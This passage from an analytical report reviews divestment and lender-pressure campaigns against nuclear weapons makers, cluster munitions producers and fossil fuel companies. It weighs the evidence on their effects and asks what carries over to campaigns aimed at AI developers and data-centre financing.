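Stoltenberg calls it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear weapons for its security and buys warships from BAE Systems, yet cannot own shares in the companies involved. According to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*, Gjedrem goes further and says it is "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

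ICAN replies that a government buying a ship pays only for the ship, while a shareholder profits from everything the company makes. It also argues that a warhead is just as indiscriminate in an ally's hands. The point about ships is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Stoltenberg, because Norway, as a NATO member, also benefits from the warheads themselves. A government that accepts NATO's nuclear protection has a harder time explaining why it should refuse the shares than critics of the alliance's nuclear strategy, who can consistently reject both.

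The proposal divided Stoltenberg's own Labour Party. Its youth leader objected to making money "at the risk of wiping out humanity" (Norway's News in English, *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, 2026), and much of the union movement is opposed (Skurdal, *Slaget står i Ap*, 2026). Before the review came out, Reuters reported that enough parties supported a change for it to pass (carried by bbc.bm, 2026). The public can comment until January 15, 2027, and parliament is due to vote in June.

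### Whether the campaign changed the industry

No large producer is known to have stopped making nuclear weapons because investors left. The nearest case in the latest edition is Jacobs, an American engineering company that Norway excluded in 2013 for helping run Britain's warhead programme. In September 2024 Jacobs spun off the business that helped manage the Nevada nuclear test site and merged it with another contractor, Amentum. Muñoz and Snyder moved Jacobs to a watchlist and added Amentum to the list of producers. The work continued under a new owner, and Jacobs says it may seek other work at Britain's nuclear sites.

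Nobody seems to have measured whether the campaign made borrowing more expensive for the producers. The theory of divestment predicts a very small effect when so few investors leave, and the producers do not appear to be short of money. Lenders increased their loans slightly between the last two editions, while underwriting rose by 43%. ICAN told the Norwegian government that the arms industry "has not lacked capital". ICAN was arguing that the industry did not need Norway's money, but this also suggests that the fund's refusal to invest had not hurt the industry much.

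A higher cost of capital would also do little to stop a warhead programme, because the government that orders the weapons can pay more. The United States often reimburses its contractors' costs and pays them while the work is under way. In July 2024 the Pentagon decided to continue with Sentinel, a new land-based nuclear missile, even though its estimated cost had risen by 81% to about $141 billion, an increase far larger than slightly higher interest on a contractor's loans would cause.

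The nuclear powers spent $118.8 billion on their weapons in 2025, 19% more than the year before, according to ICAN's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*. In March 2026 France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal for the first time since 1992. Honeywell, after two decades on Norway's exclusion list, has nuclear contracts that could be worth $75 billion or more. These trends are poor evidence about the divestment campaign's effect on individual companies, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection would have pushed spending up anyway. But they do show that governments could expand their arsenals without winning back the investors who had left.

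The campaign has been more successful at changing investors' policies. By early 2022 it had counted 101 institutions with a policy against investing in nuclear weapons. The campaigners also hope to make the weapons less acceptable to the public and to legislators. Their success at this cannot be measured by counting shares or warheads, because public opinion may shift long before a government gives up a weapon.

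### Why cluster munitions were easier

Campaigners had clearer results with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Many don't explode on landing, then kill civilians years later. Belgium banned investment in the producers in 2007, and most of the world's governments adopted a treaty against the weapons the following year. About a dozen countries have since restricted such investment by law, so banks there had to sell their holdings regardless of their opinion of the producers.

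Several companies then stopped making cluster munitions. Singapore's ST Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made them. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in August 2016 that it would end production. It blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. The US government had just held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which had used Textron's weapons in Yemen.

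Investors may have made Textron's decision to close a small weapons line easier, but lost customers explain it at least as well. The company also makes Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, so it could close the line without much damage to the rest of its business. It has not left the nuclear industry, where orders continue, and is still among the 25 producers that Muñoz and Snyder name.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions had therefore reduced demand for cluster munitions as well as the supply of finance, but even this result is not secure. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack, and Norway still excludes two companies from investment for making the weapons.

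### Europe's investors return to defence

Norway's review is part of a wider change in Europe, where governments and arms makers have pressed investors to finance rearmament. Muñoz and Snyder describe several institutions that relaxed their rules in 2025. The German insurer Allianz let its ethical funds buy nuclear weapons producers. The Swedish bank SEB began to accept producers from NATO countries. PFA, a Danish pension fund that had excluded the whole industry, cited global tensions when it allowed investment in companies such as Airbus, Thales, BAE Systems and Boeing.

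The war in Ukraine changed these investors' view of whether Europe needed nuclear weapons, or at least of whether customers would object to owning the companies that make them, though the investors had learned nothing new about the weapons' effects. An exclusion that depends on public disapproval can end when the public becomes more afraid of something else.

In a December 2025 notice on sustainable finance, the European Commission replaced the term "controversial weapons" with "prohibited weapons" and limited it to landmines, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons. It explicitly left out nuclear weapons, although a group of 12 European financial institutions had asked for a broader definition. Many European governments have joined the treaties against the four listed categories, but only a few EU countries have joined the nuclear ban treaty, and France is a nuclear power.

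### What carries over to AI

AI developers are in some ways more exposed to a divestment campaign than arms makers. A government decides how many missiles it wants and pays whatever they cost, so public opinion can hurt Lockheed Martin's missile business only by changing the government's mind. Most of an AI developer's customers are businesses and ordinary people, who can switch to a rival's model, and its researchers can find other jobs. OpenAI also needs investors' money in a way that Honeywell does not.

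Many people would miss an AI model they use at work every day, while few would notice if nuclear weapons factories closed. ABP's criteria for excluding a product were that it was harmful by its nature, that shareholders could not change that, that the world could do without it and that a global treaty aimed to eliminate it. Nuclear weapons met all four criteria. No such treaty exists for frontier AI, and people who use it would dispute that the world could do without it.

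An AI divestment campaign would also have to define what it wanted investors to avoid. Even nuclear campaigners have had to revise their definition. Since 2023 they have counted companies that build missile submarines as producers, while companies that build supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions are only on the watchlist. AI has no equivalent of a warhead. California's safety law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but that threshold determines who must follow certain rules, not which models are too dangerous to build. As chips and training methods improve, developers may also be able to build equally capable models with less computing.

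The closest thing to a prohibited AI product is a weapon that chooses and attacks people without human control. An earlier Norwegian commission proposed that the oil fund exclude the makers of such weapons, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway wealth fund must have wider human rights view when blacklisting firms*. Norway's 2021 rules did not include these weapons in their list of banned weapons, and the European Commission's notice does not mention them. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for years without agreeing on one.

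Exclusion is even harder when the companies are large. Norway excluded 14 arms makers from its fund for years at a tolerable cost, but it suspended its rules when they might have applied to companies in which the fund held up to $230 billion. The dispute was about contracts with Israel rather than the dangers of AI, so Norwegians might judge a case about catastrophic risk differently, but selling would still cost an investor as much.

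The cluster munitions campaign suggests asking AI developers for a smaller concession, such as ending one use of a model or sales to one customer. Textron stopped making one weapon and Microsoft stopped providing a few services to the Israeli military, but neither had to give up its main business.

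## Fossil-fuel divestment

The campaign against investing in fossil fuels has been much larger than the one over nuclear weapons, and researchers have studied it more closely.

The fossil-fuel divestment campaign began on American campuses. Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania had seen what coal mining did to the nearby Appalachian Mountains, and asked the college to sell its shares in the 16 largest fossil fuel companies. The Harvard Crimson's *Timeline* (2014) dates the first protests to spring 2011, while Sierra Club's *Divestment Goes Global* dates the start of the campaign to 2010. Sources also disagree about which college divested first. *Timeline* names Hampshire College in Massachusetts, which divested in December 2011, while Maine Public's *Unity College was a leader in fossil fuel divestment* (2023) names Unity College in Maine, which announced its plan in November 2012.

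In July 2012 the writer Bill McKibben argued in *Rolling Stone* that legislators were too close to the industry to act, and called for a movement like the one against apartheid. His organisation, 350.org, asked institutions to stop buying fossil fuel shares and bonds immediately and to sell the rest within five years.

The table shows how the pledges grew. The early counts come from *Voice Through Divestment* (Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo, 2023), Fortune's *How college kids helped divest $50 billion from fossil fuels* (2014), Arabella Advisors' *Measuring the Growth of the Global Fossil Fuel Divestment and Clean Energy* and 350.org's *Divestment Commitments Pass the $3.4 trillion Mark at COP21* (2015). The 2019 count comes from Common Dreams (2019). The later counts come from the advocacy group Stand.earth, in *1485 institutions with assets over $39.2 Trillion have committed to divest* (2021),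 *MOVEMENT MILESTONE* and an interview in CleanTechnica's *Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (2025).

| Date | Institutions with a pledge | Their total assets |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 181 | $50 billion |
| September 2015 | 436 | $2.6 trillion |
| December 2015 | More than 500 | $3.4 trillion |
| September 2019 | More than 1,110 | $11 trillion |
| October 2021 | 1,485 | $39.2 trillion |
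| December 2023 | More than 1,600 | $40.6 trillion |
| November 2025 | 1,667 | $40.76 trillion |

### What the trillions count

Stand.earth told CleanTechnica that the $40.76 trillion is the total assets managed by institutions that have committed to "some level" of divestment. If a fund with $100 billion promises to sell $500 million of coal shares, the total rises by $100 billion.

Many pledges are narrow. The Social Justice Resource Center's *Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database* sorts them into five categories, from "Fossil Free" down to "Coal Only". Times Higher Education's *Global university fossil fuel divestment 'nearing tipping point'* reports that some universities with a policy have little or no endowment to sell, and others have set deadlines decades away. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of institutions with pledges grew by a third but their assets more than tripled,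 so a few very large investors must account for most of the increase in assets.

*Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) found that public pension funds held 2% to 5% of their assets in fossil fuel shares. If every institution in the database had held the same proportion and sold all of it, they would have sold between $0.8 trillion and $2 trillion of shares. The true figure must be far lower than this rough upper limit, because many pledges are partial and energy companies make up a smaller part of the stock market than they did in 2013.

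In *Divestment From Fossil Fuels*, Trouvé and Naef (2025) used 30 million share ownership records for 312 fossil fuel companies from 2004 to 2021 to examine what investors sold. Some churches, universities and public pension funds did sell. In the three months after Pope Francis published his letter on the climate in 2015, 16 Catholic investors gave up 128 holdings. Among large investors, though, Trouvé and Naef describe divestment as very rare. Most investors who sold did so when the oil price fell.

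Their data are noisy for smaller investors, whose holdings can drop out of the records without a sale. For example, the data show the Irish state investment fund exiting in late 2016, but the fund's annual report says it sold in December 2018 and January 2019. Harvard, which the campaign targeted for years, appears to have sold nearly all its directly held fossil fuel shares by 2008, before the campaign began.

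### Share prices and the cost of equity

Divestment theory predicts that sales on this scale will barely move share prices. Becht and colleagues found a larger effect by studying the announcements instead of the sales. They used Twitter data to pick the 25 days on which divestment pledges spread most widely, then measured share price movements relative to those predicted from the wider market. American companies on the campaign's target list lost an average of 0.9% over three days, or $87 billion in total. Other heavy polluters, such as cement makers and airlines, lost 0.2%, although nobody had pledged to sell their shares. Shares in a comparison group of companies with good climate records did not fall.

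The losses at cement makers suggest that investors were reacting to the prospect of stricter climate policy. But days when divestment is popular on Twitter may also be days with other climate news, so the pledges may not have caused all of the losses. A three-day fall is also weak evidence that the companies' cost of capital stayed higher.

The study's main example shows how easily other news can affect its estimates. Ireland's parliament backed a bill in January 2017 ordering the state fund to sell its fossil fuel shares, and adopted it on July 12, 2018. In the weeks around the two votes, the 40 American companies with the largest reserves lost $31 billion and $21 billion, respectively, beyond what the wider market's movements would explain. The fund owned only €72 million of fossil fuel shares, and none in 24 of the 40 companies, so its sales cannot explain the losses. The price of oil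 might explain them. Brent crude fell almost 7% on July 11, 2018, after Libya said it would reopen export ports, and the estimate for Ireland adjusts for the world stock market but not for oil.

Researchers dispute the evidence of a lasting rise in the cost of equity. Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?* (2021) that companies with higher emissions earned higher returns, and that the gap widened around 2015. The higher returns suggest that investors wanted to be paid for holding these companies. Jitendra Aswani, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shiva Rajgopal replied in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?* (2023) that the link disappears when researchers measure emissions relative to a company's size. Even if the gap is real, the Paris Agreement of 2015 explains its timing at least as well as the divestment campaign does.

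### Coal and the banks

The best evidence that withholding money can change an industry comes from coal. Mines and power stations are expensive, last for decades and rely heavily on loans and bonds that banks provide or arrange. For this reason, Ansar and colleagues advised campaigners in 2013 to concentrate on bank debt. By 2021 at least 82 banks had policies against financing coal, and these banks had previously supplied 60% of the industry's debt.

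Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, first measured how strict banks' exit policies were by checking how many of 14 hypothetical deals each would forbid. The Japanese bank MUFG's policy ruled out two, and Barclays' policy ruled out 13. From 2020, Barclays refused general finance to companies that earned more than half their revenue from coal used for power, and this threshold falls to 10% in 2030.

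Coal companies may have wanted to borrow less even without such policies, so simply comparing lending before and after them would be misleading. Green and Vallee therefore looked at which banks each company had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. Two coal companies of similar size in the same country might have used different banks, only one of which later adopted a policy against coal. If these policies limit credit, companies with the stricter banks should have more trouble borrowing.

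Green and Vallee found that coal companies borrowed less when their banks had strict policies against financing coal. A company whose exposure to these policies was one standard deviation higher, roughly a typical difference between companies, raised 20% less debt a year. The effect was strongest for small companies, mining companies and those that did little besides coal. They found no sign that the affected companies made up the difference by turning to new banks or selling shares. After 2015, a power plant whose owner had one standard deviation of exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year than a plant whose owner had none.

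The estimate for borrowing is more reliable than the one for closures, because the plant data list only current owners. If exposed companies had sold their healthier plants to others, the plants they kept would look unusually likely to close, and the study would overstate the banks' effect on closures.

The effect on the climate was also modest. The 2024 draft put the reduction in emissions at about one gigaton of carbon dioxide, without counting emissions from the power that replaced the coal. The version published in 2025, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, lowers the figure to 0.62 gigatons. Coal-fired power stations emit roughly ten gigatons a year.

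Other campaigns aimed at lenders have done worse. Green and Vallee cite a study of earlier policies against mountaintop coal mining, which the banks apparently did not follow. In another study they cite, a few banks cut off American companies under government pressure, and the companies found new banks. Banks that made only broad climate commitments did not withdraw from polluters more than other banks did. The later coal policies seem to have worked because most of the industry's main lenders adopted them and because they named specific kinds of deals.

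Bond investors may also respond to climate risk. *Too-big-to-strand?* compared more than 9,000 bonds with more than 10,000 bank loans from 2007 to 2017. Bond buyers charged fossil fuel companies more when the companies' reserves lay in countries with strict climate policies. Banks generally did not, which gave the companies a reason to borrow from banks instead.

### Who takes over when others leave

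Alperen Gözlügöl, a law professor, thinks coal is an exception. In *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he argues that only a minority of studies find a real shortage of credit and that other lenders usually step in. A bank may raise suspicions about a customer's finances by dropping that customer alone, but not by leaving the whole industry. Oil companies can also offer their reserves as security. When Australian banks stopped lending to coal companies, Japanese and Chinese banks replaced them.

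Zhang's study of large loans shared between several banks likewise found that lending to polluters moved to foreign countries and to less regulated lenders. WRI's *Unloading Coal Exposure* reports that about 70 of the world's 100 largest commercial banks have committed to leave coal. But The National's *European banks have loopholes to keep financing coal, study finds* (2022) reports that a survey of 25 European banks found loopholes in their policies.

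The Australian company Whitehaven Coal shows how both accounts can be true. In 2020 its finance chief said its banks supported it well. By 2023 he said it had become "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding". Whitehaven still borrowed $1.1 billion in 2024, mostly from private credit funds, to help buy two mines from BHP and Mitsubishi. It could borrow because steelmakers wanted the coal, but it had to pay a high interest rate.

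Shares and mines can also pass to owners who care less about the climate. In 2021, under pressure from investors, the mining company Anglo American spun off its South African coal mines into a separate company, Thungela. Thungela kept mining and made very large profits the next year, when coal prices rose sharply.

Governments that own oil companies are even harder to influence. Trouvé and Naef found that Saudi Arabia owned over 94% of Saudi Aramco and Norway 69% of Equinor, and they did not count companies with no listed shares, such as Venezuela's. A state that owns an oil company for tax revenue or energy security has little reason to sell its stake because a university sold its shares.

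### From stigma to law

Ansar and colleagues expected the divestment campaign's direct financial effects to be small. They thought the greater threat to fossil fuel companies was that stigma would lead to restrictive laws. Almost every earlier campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco, South Africa and Darfur, had won such laws.

This does not show that divestment caused the laws. People who are angry about smoking will demand both divestment and regulation, so the two would appear together even if neither affected the other. With tobacco, regulation sometimes came first. Ansar and colleagues report that several American pension funds began to sell in the mid-1990s partly because the government had moved to regulate the industry more strictly. Only about 80 of more than 1,000 likely candidates for divestment sold much of their tobacco stock, so it is hard to credit divestment with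 most of what later happened to the industry.

Becht and colleagues cite Ireland as a case where divestment led to a climate law, but a coalition deal explains that law better. Three years after its divestment act, Ireland passed a law that aims to cut emissions by 51% between 2018 and 2030 and ends new licences for oil and gas exploration. The Green Party had joined the government in 2020 on the condition that Ireland cut emissions by an average of 7% a year, or about half over the decade. The divestment act may have helped make such a policy respectable.

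The evidence that the campaign changed public debate is firmer. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman analysed tens of thousands of American news articles from 2011 to 2015 for *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (2019). They found that as the campaign drew attention, previously marginal ideas received more coverage, including a carbon tax, which the United States still has not adopted nationally.

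Stigma can also provoke laws that protect the stigmatized industry. In 2021 Texas barred its state pension funds from investing through financial companies that "boycott" energy companies, and other Republican states passed similar laws. Banks and fund managers then risked losing business if they sided with the campaigners.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

While campaigners urged investors to sell, a new investment firm called Engine No. 1 bought about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and sought to replace some of the company's directors. At the annual meeting in May 2021, its nominees won three of the board's 12 seats. No divestment pledge had produced such a visible change at a large oil company.

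Engine No. 1's argument was mainly financial, so investors who did not care about the climate could also support its four board candidates. ExxonMobil had lost $22.4 billion in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for oil, and its shares had underperformed its rivals' for years. Engine No. 1 blamed expensive projects that made sense only if oil prices stayed high, and complained that none of the independent directors had worked in the energy industry. Its candidates included a former oil refining executive and a former renewable fuels executive.

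Engine No. 1 also had allies with far more shares. The big public pension funds in California and New York backed it, and the proxy adviser ISS recommended three of its candidates. BlackRock voted for three of the candidates, while Vanguard and State Street each voted for two. These three managers together held about a fifth of the company. ExxonMobil had one vote per share and no controlling owner, so their support was enough to decide the result. Engine No. 1 budgeted about $30 million for the campaign, which is still more than most small shareholders can afford.

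ExxonMobil's business changed much less than its board. In January 2022 the company set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel. In 2023 it agreed to buy the shale oil producer Pioneer for about $60 billion, and it plans to produce considerably more oil and gas by 2030. The new directors may have made spending more disciplined, but higher oil prices after Russia invaded Ukraine restored the company's profits and weakened the financial case for moving away from oil.

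The company also became harder to challenge. In January 2024 it sued the Dutch group Follow This and Arjuna Capital, the firm behind the first AI misinformation proposals, over a climate proposal they had filed. The investors withdrew the proposal, but a judge dismissed the case only after Arjuna promised not to file similar proposals. The company's 2025 ballot contained no shareholder proposals. That September it introduced a programme that lets small shareholders have their votes cast automatically every year as the board recommends.

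At Alphabet or Meta, the founders' votes would have defeated Engine No. 1 no matter how many outside shareholders supported it. At Microsoft the same campaign could succeed, but the challenger would have to show that the board was costing shareholders money, which would be difficult at a company whose AI business has grown so fast.

Becht (2025) argues in *Voice Through Divestment* that investors need not choose between selling and engaging, because public disapproval can make private talks more effective. The divestment campaign may well have helped Engine No. 1 by persuading fund managers that climate policy threatened oil companies' profits. An investor can also sell while others keep up the pressure. The Irish fund had used an outside firm, Hermes, to engage with companies and vote on its behalf. After the fund sold, Hermes kept talking to fossil fuel companies for its other clients.

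### The retreat from 2023 to 2026

The vote at ExxonMobil was close to the high point of investor pressure over the climate. That same month, 61% of votes at Chevron supported a request to cut the emissions from its products. Similar requests won 33% in 2022 and about 10% in 2023. Shareholders kept filing more climate and environmental proposals until 2024, according to Raimonde, but support was already falling.

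Investors and banks also left climate alliances. Vanguard quit the main climate group for asset managers in December 2022. In February 2024 the fund arms of JPMorgan and State Street left Climate Action 100+, which had coordinated investor pressure on the largest polluters, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the start of 2025, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

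Members left partly because Republican officials had threatened them with lawsuits and lost business, and partly because investors who had sold oil shares missed large gains during the 2022 energy crisis. A bank that joined when fossil fuels looked unprofitable and membership was popular had little reason to stay once neither was true.

In May 2026 Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group, announced that it was closing. It had set out to test whether investors could hold Canadian banks and large polluters to their voluntary climate promises, and concluded that this "only works at the margins" without broader laws and regulation. That conclusion deserves some weight because such groups have an incentive to exaggerate their success. In the United States, the SEC's plan to end Rule 14a-8 would make it harder for climate investors to file shareholder proposals, according to *SEC Move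 Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies on Climate Action* (Attanayake, 2026).

### How AI compares with coal

Data centres, like coal plants, depend on debt. They cost billions of dollars, take years to pay off, and are increasingly financed with loans tied to a single site. In late 2025 banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG arranged about $38 billion of loans for two data centre projects in Texas and Wisconsin, which Oracle planned to use to provide computing power to OpenAI. If most large banks refused such loans, some data centres would probably cost more or open later. The companies that build and rent them out would suffer most, since Green and Vallee found the largest effects at small companies with a single line of business. Alphabet and Microsoft would suffer less because they have plenty of other income.

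Environmental groups also fought coal plants town by town, and the delays made the plants riskier to finance. People living near data centres now object to higher electricity bills, strain on the grid and water use. The law professor Jill Fisch told Raimonde that delayed or cancelled projects are a financial risk for the companies, and a lender would have to take that risk into account. But opponents of a data centre may be satisfied if it moves to another county or supplies its own power, which would not make the models trained there any safer.

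Coal was also losing customers, because power companies could replace it with gas, wind or solar power. A bank that stopped financing coal gave up a shrinking business and could lend to its replacements. AI customers can switch developers but have no comparable replacement for the industry as a whole, so a bank that refused to finance any AI developer would give up one of its fastest-growing sources of business. Private credit funds, chipmakers and Gulf states are already eager to provide that financing instead.

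Lenders would also need a rule they could apply. Barclays can check a company's accounts for the share of revenue that comes from coal, and a new coal plant is easy to recognise. A data centre looks the same whether its tenant trains a frontier model or stores photographs, and the tenant may change after the bank has lent the money. A bank could require the borrower to rent only to developers that publish safety tests and let outsiders check them. This would resemble Barclays' detailed conditions more than a general promise to support responsible AI. No large bank is publicly known to have adopted such a policy.

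Even a strict lending policy would affect AI development slowly. Green and Vallee measured how coal policies affected plants over several years, and those plants can run for half a century. AI developers release new models every few months and can train them in existing data centres, so refusing a loan today would mostly affect models that are still years away.
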